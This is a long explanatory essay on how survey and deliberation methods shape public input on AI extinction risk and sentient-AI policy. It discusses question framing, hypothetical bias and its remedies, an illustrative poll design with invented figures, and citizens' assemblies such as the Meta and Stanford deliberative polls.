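The way a survey asks for a probability can change the answer enormously. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict long-term risks, surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample familiar odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

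The institute changed two things at once, so the result doesn't show whether the examples or the format mattered more. Several examples were very rare events, which may have lowered the answers. Percentages may have raised them, because people rarely use percentages for anything below 1%. In the discussion below *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected the effect to be smaller among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

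Treating either 2% or 1 in 30 million as the public's settled belief would be a mistake. A government that needs a probability also has better sources than public surveys. On 38 short-range questions from the institute's forecasting project that had resolved by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters did substantially better than educated members of the public, although both groups underestimated AI progress.

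Some people who give a number would not have thought of the risk unprompted. In 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and estimated from their answers that 9% of the public would name AI. In 2023, about 17% of Britons had picked AI from a list provided by YouGov, even though they chose only about two causes on average. Seeing AI on the list may have reminded people of it or reassured them that it wasn't a silly answer.

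### From the value of a life to the value of avoiding extinction

Economists can avoid asking about extinction by starting from what people accept for ordinary risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,000 a year to do a job that adds a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of death. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. US government agencies use values of around $10 million per life when they decide which safety rules are worthwhile. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, applies that figure to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

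1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

This amount is more than a year's US economic output per person, about $85,000, but it is a single payment to protect the rest of a person's life. If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that spending 5% to 10% of income each year could be justified.

The calculation assumes that the dollar value people put on a risk rises in proportion to its probability. But a worker who would accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk. The calculation also treats extinction as no worse than the same number of separate deaths, gives no weight to future generations, and assumes that money could remove the whole risk.

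Jones relaxes the last assumption in a fuller model. In the baseline version, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 0.5%, or a life is valued at $5 million, the figure falls to 8.3%. Across many random combinations of assumptions, the average was above 8%.

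In Jones's equation, with his other baseline figures, the best amount to spend falls to zero when the risk is as low as about 0.24%, or roughly 1 in 400.

A government that took the probability from a survey could therefore reach almost any conclusion about how much to spend. If the risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, Rethink Priorities' median of 15% works out to about 2% per decade, twice Jones's baseline. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2% works out to about 0.26% per decade, which is barely enough to justify any spending. If the probability were 1 in 30 million, removing the entire risk would be worth 33 cents per person.

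Jones finds some support in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. The comparison also gives a reason for caution, because an earlier model that Jones helped build, which assumed a death rate of 0.44%, implied that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, much more than it actually gave up. However, the actual sacrifice gave only partial protection, and Jones doesn't suggest it was the right amount.

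*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also derives very large payments from a model, in which a planner acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If it loses value faster than was assumed for the 70% figure, the planner would either refuse to build the AI or sacrifice almost everything to make it safe.

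Surveys could inform the value judgements in these models, such as how much future generations should count and whether it is worse for everyone to die together than for the same number to die separately. They can also add to the evidence from wages about how people trade money against their own safety. But the public has no special knowledge of how likely extinction is or how much of the risk a safety programme would remove, and Jones's results depend heavily on both.

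### A scope test for AI risk

The AI polls quoted in earlier sections had no questions about what people would pay to reduce a given risk by a given amount, so they could not include this kind of scope test.

Answers to a single version of such a question would be hard to interpret. The imaginary inspectorate from earlier cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the disaster would kill everyone, the inspectorate is worth $10,000 a year to each person by Jones's arithmetic. Anyone who believed the numbers and valued their life at the official rate would therefore pay a $300 tax. Those who refused might be objecting to the tax or the plan, or might have skipped over the numbers.

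Researchers could test whether the numbers affect people's answers by asking how much they would pay for a policy and randomly giving each person one of two versions of the question. In one version the policy halves a 1% risk of AI catastrophe, and in the other it halves a 10% risk. The second policy removes 5 percentage points of risk instead of 0.5, so people should be willing to pay nearly ten times as much for it, as long as the amounts are small compared with their incomes. If people notice only the word "half", both groups will offer about the same amount. Each person should see just one version, because those who see both may raise their second answer to look consistent.

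The test wouldn't need a huge sample. If answers varied about as much as they did in the bird survey, 400 usable answers per version would give a margin of error of about $22 on the difference between the means. That is precise enough to detect a rise from $80 to $160.

Researchers could instead ask each person whether they would pay a fixed price and compare how many say yes, the format the NOAA panel preferred. The prices would have to go very high. In another experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, on oil spills, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 when asked about that price, but only 3% offered $1,000 or more when asked to name their own amount.

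If people offered the same amount for both AI policies, two additions to the survey would help explain why. It could ask people what they thought the risk was, since someone who rejected the 10% figure may have been valuing a much smaller cut. It could also give other respondents the same pair of risks for a familiar danger, such as dying in a car crash. If answers change with the numbers for cars but not for AI, people probably find the AI scenario hard to believe or imagine. If answers change for neither, people probably have trouble with probabilities in general.

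Survey answers can still mislead a regulator if the amount people would pay rises with the reduction in risk, but less than proportionally. For example, if people would pay $60 to halve the 1% risk and $180 to halve the 10% risk, the survey would pass the scope test, but the first answer would work out at $120 per percentage point of risk removed and the second at $36. A regulator could make the same safety rule look more than three times as valuable by quoting the version with the smaller risk.

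## Which question designs give more reliable answers?

Economists have tried to reduce hypothetical bias by warning respondents about it, asking them to swear to tell the truth, discounting answers they weren't sure of, and telling them that officials would see the results. Researchers usually judge these remedies by whether survey answers move closer to real payments. The evidence therefore applies more directly to questions about paying a tax for AI safety than to questions about whether a machine's suffering matters.

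### Warning respondents about the bias

A cheap talk script, which people read just before the main question, explains that survey respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, suggests why, and asks them to answer as if the money were real. In *Unbiased Value Estimates for Environmental Goods*, Cummings and Taylor (1999) tested a long script on students in a laboratory, and the gap between hypothetical and real answers disappeared for several public goods.

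Later results were weaker. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, pooled 67 studies and found that scripts lower stated values by about 20% on average. A cut of that size would reduce the median ratio of stated to real payments found by Murphy and colleagues from 1.35 to 1.08, close to the ideal of 1, but would reduce their mean ratio only from 2.6 to about 2.1.

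Penn and Hu found that scripts work better where the real gap is larger, which suggests that they do more than push every answer down. That is a concern because the script tells people that others answer too high, so it might lower honest answers too. Scripts also worked better for public goods, and when researchers combined them with a reminder about the household budget or another remedy.

Some of the disappointing results may come from poor scripts. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga reviewed 172 articles that published their scripts (*Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*). Only 10% of the scripts described the bias, explained it and discussed what it would mean for decisions, as the original script had. Of the twelve articles that tested whether the script worked, three found that it did and four had mixed results. In one of the mixed cases, a study of apples, the script significantly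 lowered what people would pay for only one feature, and hypothetical choices still differed from real ones.

*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) raises a different objection to reminding people that a question is hypothetical. The reminder may convince them that their answers won't affect anything, which would leave them no practical reason to answer carefully.

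### Promising to tell the truth

An honesty oath doesn't suggest which way people are likely to err. In *Preference Elicitation under Oath*, Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2013) asked people to swear on their honour to answer honestly before bidding in an auction. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so nobody could gain by bidding more or less than the item was worth to them.

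In some of the auctions, the researchers set what the item was worth to each bidder, so they knew what an honest bid would be. In an earlier version of the paper, Jacquemet, Joule and colleagues (2009) report that hypothetical auctions with an oath produced better bids than auctions for real money, which is surprising if money is supposed to guarantee honesty. Extra training didn't change the result, which counts against the explanation that the auction rules are confusing and the oath made people think harder about them.

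In other auctions, people bid to protect dolphins, and nobody knew the correct answers. The oath reduced the number of very high bids and led some people who would have bid nothing to bid a positive amount. A remedy that corrects errors in both directions would be especially useful for AI surveys, where people may overstate their support for some policies and understate it for others.

Jacquemet, Luchini and Shogren then tested the oath in a hypothetical referendum in *Referenda Under Oath*. People who signed were significantly less likely to vote for the public good. Johnston and colleagues think the evidence is too limited to recommend oaths in general, because it is unclear how oaths work and they might affect answers in unintended ways. An oath would also do little about respondents who lie to collect a fee, because they can sign it and still lie.

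### Counting only people who are sure

In a certainty follow-up, researchers ask people who said "yes" how sure they are, often on a scale from 1 to 10, and count a "yes" as a "no" if the person's certainty is below a cutoff. Suppose 50 out of 100 people say they would pay. If 20 of them rate their certainty as 10 and another 10 people rate theirs as 8 or 9, support is 50% with no cutoff, 30% with a cutoff of 8, and 20% with a cutoff of 10.

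In *Using donation mechanisms to value nonuse benefits from public goods*, Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997) compared real donations with hypothetical ones. The donations were for removing dirt roads at the Grand Canyon, according to an appendix from the National Academies Press. Champ and colleagues found the certainty question promising for distinguishing people who would really donate from those who wouldn't.

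People can leave voluntary giving to others, so Champ and colleagues treated the donations as a lower bound on what the project was worth to them. A cutoff chosen to match donations would therefore understate how many people would vote for a tax that everyone had to pay.

*Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions* (Penn and Hu, 2023) found that adjusting answers with follow-up certainty questions reduces stated values more than cheap talk does, and that it can remove the bias completely or overcorrect for it. *What Differences Do Certainty and Cheap Talk Make* (Koford) found that accounting for certainty in a survey about the value of higher education cut stated values to between a quarter and a third of their original level. If people in that survey had overstated by the typical 35%, the correction was far too large.

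In *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009) compared two follow-up formats, the 10-point scale and a choice between "probably sure" and "definitely sure", and note that both have eliminated the bias in some studies. Choosing the cutoff is harder. Loomis (2014) points out that analysts can use certainty scales to bring stated values down to the level of actual cash contributions, but only if they already know that level. Otherwise, an advocate could choose the cutoff that gave the most convenient figure. The usual method also changes only "yes" answers, so it can never raise support, even if many people who said "no" were just as unsure.

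### Telling people who will see the results

In *Truth in Consequentiality* (2012), Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau tested the theory of consequential questions with 220 people in Quebec City. Each person voted on 12 proposals to plant trees on farmland, at prices from C$10 to C$75. For 165 of them, the researchers drew one proposal or result at random, and if it passed, everyone in the room paid and the trees were planted. Three projects went ahead. The other 55 people voted with no money at stake.

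The researchers told everyone that policymakers would receive the results. Even so, people in the hypothetical group valued a typical project at C$59.63 on average, 32% more than the C$45.05 average in the main group, which voted for real.

Vossler and colleagues also asked people how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. In the hypothetical group, 25 of the 55 answered weakly, very weakly or not at all. Among the other 30, stated values did not differ significantly from real ones. The announcement alone had not closed the gap, so pollsters who tell people that officials will see the results should also check whether they believe it.

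This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because 30 people are too few to show that two sets of values are equal. The researchers also didn't randomly assign who believed the announcement. People who trust the government to listen may be more careful in general, in which case convincing others that it will listen wouldn't make them as accurate. Vossler and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for hotly debated topics, where people have fixed political views and more reason to exaggerate. AI regulation may already be such a topic.

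A pollster can use this remedy only if the statement given to respondents is true. A sentence such as "The staff of a Senate committee will receive these results" requires an arrangement with the committee, and few AI surveys have had one.

### The 2017 guidance

Johnston and colleagues wrote their guidance to update the NOAA panel's 1993 advice. They concluded that the most promising approach was a consequential question, meaning one that people believe could affect a decision, with a payment that nobody could avoid if the policy went ahead. Vossler was one of the twelve authors, so their preference for consequential questions over oaths or cheap talk isn't surprising.

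They also advise that the questionnaire should describe the present situation, the proposed change and how the change would come about, and check that people understand and believe all three. It should avoid words such as "high" and "low" unless it defines them. Researchers should test drafts on at least four to six focus groups, and more when the subject is unfamiliar. They should draw a random sample from a known list, ask each person a single yes-or-no question where possible, and add questions that show why people answered as they did.

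The guidance also relaxes some of the NOAA panel's rules. Interviews no longer have to be in person, and surveys don't always have to include an option not to vote. When researchers removed that option, the people who would have chosen it mostly voted "no", so the measured support barely changed.

Johnston and colleagues also advise against accepting or rejecting a survey because of a single test. A survey that fails a scope test may still be informative if people understood the question and responded sensibly to the price. MARBEFES (2026), a European project on marine biodiversity, drew on this guidance for its own guide to designing such surveys. The later reviews of cheap talk and certainty questions refine the advice about those remedies, but surveys still need a believable decision and payment.

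### Questions without a price

For the many AI questions that have no obvious price, the simplest improvement is to stop asking people whether they agree with a statement. In an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Asking people to choose between the two views avoids this tendency to agree with either statement.

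When a survey question asks people to choose between a policy and an alternative, the alternative should be what would happen without the policy. The AI Policy Institute's forced-choice questions showed that support for a ban can depend heavily on whether the alternative is safety standards or no regulation.

Mentioning a policy's downsides can matter just as much. Marius Busemeyer and Julian Garritzmann asked people in eight European countries whether governments should spend more on education. Support was much lower among people who were told the money would come from higher taxes, more debt or cuts elsewhere. A question about AI policy could mention a one-year delay in new medical treatments, for example, as long as the delay is plausible. Inventing an alarming downside biases the question as much as mentioning none.

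Showing respondents arguments from both sides gives them some of the information they would hear in a campaign, and it probably lowered support for banning slaughterhouses in the Rethink Priorities survey. But the pollster still has to choose the arguments, and may choose stronger ones for one side. Supporters and opponents could instead each write the arguments for their own side, within the same word limit.

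A "no opinion" option discourages people from making up an answer, as George Bishop and colleagues found when they asked about a law that didn't exist. But some people choose it to avoid thinking about the question, so the share who choose it overstates how many have no view. Pollsters can offer the option, ask those who choose it which way they lean, and report those leanings separately from the opinions people gave at first.

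### Rankings, budgets and credits

Ranking questions make people prioritise among AI risks instead of rating them all as very important. Duane Alwin and Jon Krosnick compared ratings and rankings of the qualities that parents want in children. The two methods put the qualities in much the same order on average, but differed on which ones parents tend to value together. Ranking is harder than choosing a favourite, and it doesn't show whether people would give up anything even for the item they rank first.

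In a fixed-budget question, people divide 100 points or an imaginary sum of money among several problems. This would suit a government deciding how much to spend on AI bias and how much on AI catastrophe, because more for one means less for the other. But the answers depend on how the pollster divides up the list. A person who splits the points evenly among AI and four other problems gives AI 20%. If the pollster replaces "AI" with three separate AI risks and the person still splits the points evenly, those risks get 43% in total. Craig Fox and colleagues found that people divide money differently among charities when researchers group the charities differently.

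Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel. Each person gets a limited number of credits to spend on votes for or against several proposals. One vote on a proposal uses 1 credit, two votes use 4, three use 9, and *n* votes use *n*². With 100 credits, someone could cast ten votes on one proposal or five votes on each of four. Because each extra vote on a proposal uses more credits than the last, people spend heavily on a proposal only if they care about it much more than the others.

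Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues compared quadratic voting with ordinary rating scales in two randomised experiments in 2021. When people had enough credits, their votes matched the choices they made with something real at stake more closely than ratings did. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting in 2019 to prioritise spending bills, so it is practical for at least some real decisions.

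The credits are worthless outside the survey, and someone who cares deeply about every proposal has the same 100 to spend as someone who barely cares about any. Quadratic voting could therefore show that a person cares more about AI catastrophe than AI welfare, but not that they care much about either. As with fixed budgets, the results also depend on what else is on the list.

Researchers could use conjoint tables, which came closest to the real votes in the Swiss citizenship study, to present AI laws with different costs, enforcers and definitions of the banned systems. They could then estimate how much each feature matters to respondents without asking about it directly.

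The tree-planting experiment suggests that hypothetical bias may distort such comparisons less than it distorts the amounts. In the main group that voted for real, an extra 100 metres of trees was worth C$3.90 and an extra row was worth C$12.48. In the hypothetical group, the figures were C$6.30 and C$17.63. Both hypothetical amounts were too high, but in each group 100 metres was worth about a third of a row. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it is a reason to trust conjoint surveys more about which features of an AI law matter most than about how many people would vote for it.

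### Which remedies suit moral questions?

Oaths are the easiest remedy to use for moral questions, because they ask people to be honest without mentioning money. If people who had signed an oath were less likely to say that society should protect sentient AI, the usual survey figures would look inflated. But researchers couldn't confirm that the answers given under oath were more accurate, whereas they could in auctions where they knew what the item was worth.

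Asking respondents how certain they are helps describe their moral views. A legislator would want to know whether the people who favour AI rights are sure or only guessing. Counting unsure "yes" answers as "no" is much harder to justify, because nobody has data on real moral choices about sentient AI with which to set the certainty cutoff.

Cheap talk is the least suitable of these designs. Respondents read a script warning them that answers to such questions are usually too high. Researchers know this is true when people say how much they would pay for something, but not whether it is true of moral judgements. The warning could also make people who are embarrassed by their sympathy for AI hide it even more.

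Telling people that officials will see the results makes sense for a question about a law, but not for one about whether a machine's suffering matters, because no official decides that. Adding a cost also suits only the question about a law. A survey that aims to measure both values and policy preferences therefore needs a separate question for each.

Researchers could run a partial test with real money by giving each respondent a $5 bonus and letting them donate some of it to an organization that works on AI welfare or AI safety. Comparing these donations with what a similar group of respondents say they would donate would measure hypothetical bias for AI. As in the Grand Canyon case, the donations would understate what people value, and deciding whether to give away $5 is very different from deciding whether to support a national law.

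### Rewriting a question about sentient AI

A pollster could put the AIMS statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs" in a short poll, without the definition of sentience that AIMS provides, and ask 400 people whether they agree.

The first improvement is to restore a definition. Another 400 people read that a sentient AI is "a system with experiences that feel good or bad to it", then rate the same statement. If agreement changes, some people in the first group had something else in mind, perhaps any robot that acts human. The pollster can also ask whether a system that recognises faces but feels nothing would count as sentient, since anyone who says "yes" is not using the definition.

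Another 2,400 people read the definition and then say whether they would vote for or against a US law to stop companies developing sentient AI, or are not sure. People no longer have a statement to agree with. The new wording also drops "global", since Americans can't vote on other countries' laws.

Respondents next read that the law would raise prices and cost each household $20, $100 or $300 a year, with the amount chosen at random. Economists would have to check that these amounts are plausible. Support should fall as the cost rises. If it doesn't, people probably ignored the amount or didn't believe it, and asking what they expected to pay would help show which.

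The question also needs to say what happens if the ban fails. Half the respondents would read that companies could then build sentient AI without special rules. The other half would read that companies could build it but must meet safety and welfare standards. Much lower support for the ban in the second group would mean that many supporters mainly want some kind of regulation and would accept less than a ban.

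Both halves see one argument for the law and one against, in random order. The pollster also varies the wording. Some people read that the law would "forbid" companies to develop sentient AI, and others read that it would "not allow" them to. The two wordings mean the same thing, but they can produce different answers. In an experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 46% of Americans wanted to forbid public speeches against democracy, while 62% said the country should not allow them. If the results differ between the two wordings, the pollster should report both.

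After voting, people rate their certainty from 1 to 10 and say whether they were thinking mainly of protecting AI systems, protecting people, or something else. Legislators can use the ratings to estimate how much support might disappear in a campaign, and the stated reasons to avoid mistaking fear of AI for sympathy with it.

The last addition is a scope check. Half the respondents read that the law would prevent one in ten of the sentient systems that companies would otherwise build, and half read that it would prevent nine in ten. At the same cost, the more effective law should get more votes. Some people may support both laws equally because they think building even one such system is wrong. Their stated reasons would help distinguish them from people who didn't notice the number.

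Combining three costs, two alternatives, two wordings and two levels of effectiveness gives 24 versions, each seen by 100 people. That sample is too small to say much about any one version, but the pollster can combine versions. Each pairing of a cost with an alternative then has 400 people and a margin of error of about 5 points. Comparing the two wordings, or the two levels of effectiveness, gives groups of 1,200 people each and a margin of about 4 points on the difference. Weighting would widen these margins somewhat.

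The results might look like this, using invented numbers. The numbers in brackets include only people who rated their certainty at 8 or more.

| If the law fails | $20 a year | $100 a year | $300 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 54% (36%) | 46% (29%) | 38% (22%) |
| Safety and welfare standards | 31% (18%) | 25% (14%) | 19% (10%) |

Suppose also that 39% would vote for the more effective law and 32% for the less effective one, averaged over all the costs and alternatives. The 7-point difference exceeds its margin of error, so the law's effectiveness influenced at least some people's answers.

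The pollster could then report that between 19% and 54% would vote for a ban, depending on its cost and on what would happen without it. These figures come from different questions, so the range isn't a margin of error. Each figure also has its own uncertainty. Suppose 16% were undecided in the version with 54% support. The eventual vote for the ban could be as high as 70% if they all decided to support it, or as low as 36% if only its firmest supporters voted for it.

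A legislator considering a bill that would cost households about $100 a year, with a bill on standards ready to replace it, should use the 25% figure rather than the 54%, even if most people in the first group agreed with the original statement.

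## Does briefing and discussion improve public input?

Reading one argument for a ban on sentient AI and one against takes about a minute, whereas deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies give people days to learn about an issue and argue over it. More than 1,000 such assemblies have taken place worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, and several have been about AI.

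### From invitation to final questionnaire

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should behave. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), YouGov first surveyed 16,344 members of its panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which was to answer the questions twice with no discussion in between.

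Participants received a briefing, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. They discussed the proposals by video in small groups over a weekend. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members to talk and intervened when someone was rude. Each group agreed on questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everyone. In the end, 1,545 participants and 1,108 people in the control group completed the final questionnaire.

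The control group matters because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the event. One proposal would let chatbots respond to users' emotional cues, as long as users knew. On a scale from 0 to 10, German participants rated it 0.40 points higher after the discussions, while the German control group's rating fell by about 0.22. The estimated effect of taking part is the difference between those changes, 0.62 points.

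A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and longer, and its members write recommendations together instead of only answering a questionnaire. The EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, held one in November 2025 and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). It wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 who completed a survey, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers picked 40 by a lottery weighted to balance age, sex, education and politics. The members heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues, and wrote 20 proposals.

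### What people concluded about AI

The Meta event made participants somewhat more positive about AI. The share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. Opinions on the specific proposals changed less. American participants' ratings moved significantly more or less than the control group's on only four of about 36 proposals, and chance alone would produce about two. Spain had eleven such differences.

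Discussion also helped some undecided people take a side. Before the event, 26% of German participants thought informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance. Afterwards, 37% did. Opposition stayed at about 50%, while "don't know" answers fell from 13% to 5%.

Later events were about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, covers an October 2024 event with about 900 participants in five countries and about 1,000 people in control groups. Participants wanted to choose what agents remembered about them. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India joined a forum backed by Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured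 agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if users had to approve the final action. Regulators can directly use information about what would resolve an objection, which ordinary polls rarely provide.

Governments' own choices have received less attention. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals from a Colorado law about AI that helps make decisions on jobs, healthcare and housing. The poll had 202 participants nationwide and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the Colorado results can show only large majorities. *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024) describes a panel of 60 randomly selected citizens in Belgium who met for three weekends in 2024 and produced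 nine key messages about AI in Europe.

These events mostly concerned AI that people already use, though the Swiss assembly came closer to the subject of catastrophe. In the survey beforehand, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its general message, the assembly called for limits on AI making decisions by itself, but none of its 20 proposals dealt specifically with losing control of AI. Members may have thought other problems were more urgent or followed the experts' choice of topics. They also urged people to "avoid humanizing AI".

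The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that collects public views on AI, asked people about AI consciousness. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* says the Global Dialogues reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 36% of 1,023 people had experienced moments when an AI seemed genuinely conscious or understanding. Agnew takes this to mean that a third of people have considered that AI might be conscious. But someone could feel that a chatbot understood their problem without wondering whether it had experiences.

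The Global Dialogues are also closer to a survey than to a deliberative poll. Participants type answers and vote on other people's answers, without a weekend of briefing and group discussion. The results are useful as first impressions from many countries. When asked what would be convincing evidence of consciousness, 58% chose spontaneous questions showing curiosity, 54% chose learning and adapting over time, and only 37% chose statements of empathy. Agnew points out that the most advanced models already do most of the things people find convincing, so belief in AI consciousness could spread without any new scientific evidence.

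### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares argue that advanced AI threatens to wipe out humanity. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions.

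Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after a public event. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

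| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Neither median estimates public opinion, because people who attend an evening talk about human extinction are not typical of the public. Before the talk, 93% of these people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The rise doesn't show how the talk would affect the public either, since a less interested audience might find it less persuasive. Half of the attendees are also missing from the comparison. If unimpressed people left early or skipped the second survey, the comparison would overstate the average change.

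Without a control group, the study can't show how much of the change came from the event. Some people may have reconsidered because they answered the same question twice. A better study would have randomly assigned people who wanted to attend to this talk or a later one, and surveyed both groups at the same times. Even then, a difference between the groups wouldn't show whether people found the arguments convincing or felt pressure to agree with the speaker, a problem Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

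The pattern in the table is less informative than it looks, because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. People whose views had just changed may have decided they had known little before. Also, unlike a deliberative poll, the event had no opposing expert. Kestin raised objections, but Soares answered them.

### Citizens' panels on machines that may suffer

A government may have to decide how to treat an AI system before scientists agree on whether it can suffer. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) proposes dividing this decision between experts and a citizens' panel. Experts would judge whether the system is a "sentience candidate". A system qualifies if there is evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough evidence to identify risks to its welfare and design precautions. The panel would then judge which precautions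 are proportionate.

Birch wants the public involved because precautions require trade-offs between different kinds of harm. A moratorium on research that risks creating sentient AI might prevent terrible suffering, but might also sacrifice large economic gains. Neither scientists nor ethicists have special authority to say which matters more, and Birch calls it the "tyranny of expert values" if they decide anyway. Politicians are accountable to voters, but have little reason to spend time on beings that can't vote.

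Suppose experts decide that a companion chatbot is a sentience candidate and may suffer when users abuse it. The panel could consider doing nothing, withdrawing the chatbot, or licensing it on condition that it can end abusive conversations. Birch suggests four tests:

- **Permissible in principle:** the option must not violate basic rights or the panel's deepest shared values.
- **Adequate:** it must reduce the risk to a level the panel accepts or, if that is impossible, as far as any permissible option can.
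- **Reasonably necessary:** it must not impose more harm than adequacy requires. If the licence does enough, withdrawing the chatbot fails this test.
- **Consistent:** it must fit with how society treats comparable risks.

Experts would estimate how much each option reduces the risk and say how confident they are. Elected politicians could still reject the panel's advice, and a referendum might settle a conflict between the panel and a government's core policies.

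Birch recommends a panel of at least 150 members, who would hear evidence together, talk in groups of 10 to 25, and vote. The margin of error for a random sample of 150 is about 8 points, so a different sample could easily reverse a 55–45 vote. The panel could also add members to speak for groups it had left out, including AI systems. Finding people to speak for AI systems might be hard, because those who know a system best may work for the company selling it.

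Facts and values can't be cleanly separated. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on the book, argues that Birch doesn't adequately address the values already present in the science. For example, to apply the definition of a sentience candidate, experts must judge what would be "irresponsible to ignore", which depends on how bad they think it would be to miss a case of suffering. They could therefore settle some of the most contested questions before the panel meets.

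Experts can also steer a panel by choosing its options. Birch describes how Climate Assembly UK voted on shortlists that experts drew up, and the shortlists seem to have left out some radical plans. Birch proposes publishing the list early and letting affected groups add feasible options.

Panels might also be too timid. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) find it hard to imagine them acting boldly against entrenched human interests. In the 2026 AIMS survey, only 37% of people with an opinion placed sentient AIs in the moral circle, so a representative panel would probably start out unsympathetic. The legal scholar John Adenitire similarly worries that Birch's search for common ground among people with very different ethics could leave animals with minimal protection. He thinks a rights-based approach would protect them better but is less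 likely to be adopted.

Discussion might make assembly members more sympathetic. The RSPCA, a British animal charity, commissioned a citizens' assembly on animal welfare in 2025, and one member says it changed his attitude towards animals (McKeown, 2025, *Why I’m telling government it’s ‘time to walk the walk’*). This is weak evidence, because it comes from one enthusiastic member of an assembly organised for an animal charity. The effect also may not carry over to AI, since people can meet animals more easily than sentient machines.

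Some supporters of deliberation would give the public a wider role than Birch would. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, argues that society may disagree deeply about whether AI is conscious and that continuing public deliberation should be central to handling that disagreement. Birch would leave experts to assess the evidence about sentience, partly because the genome-editing panels Birch advised deferred to scientists on facts but disagreed with them about values.

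### Is deliberated opinion better?

Participants learn something. In the 2023 Meta event, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up, rose from 34% to 50% among Americans and from 40% to 60% among Germans. Still, half the Americans got the answer wrong after a weekend on the subject. Chang and colleagues give knowledge scores only for participants, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions before.

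Some effects of deliberation last. In 2019, James Fishkin, who devised deliberative polling, and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend of deliberation. About a year later, participants still differed from a control group in how they intended to vote. This lasting effect doesn't show that deliberation improved their judgment, since propaganda can have lasting effects too.

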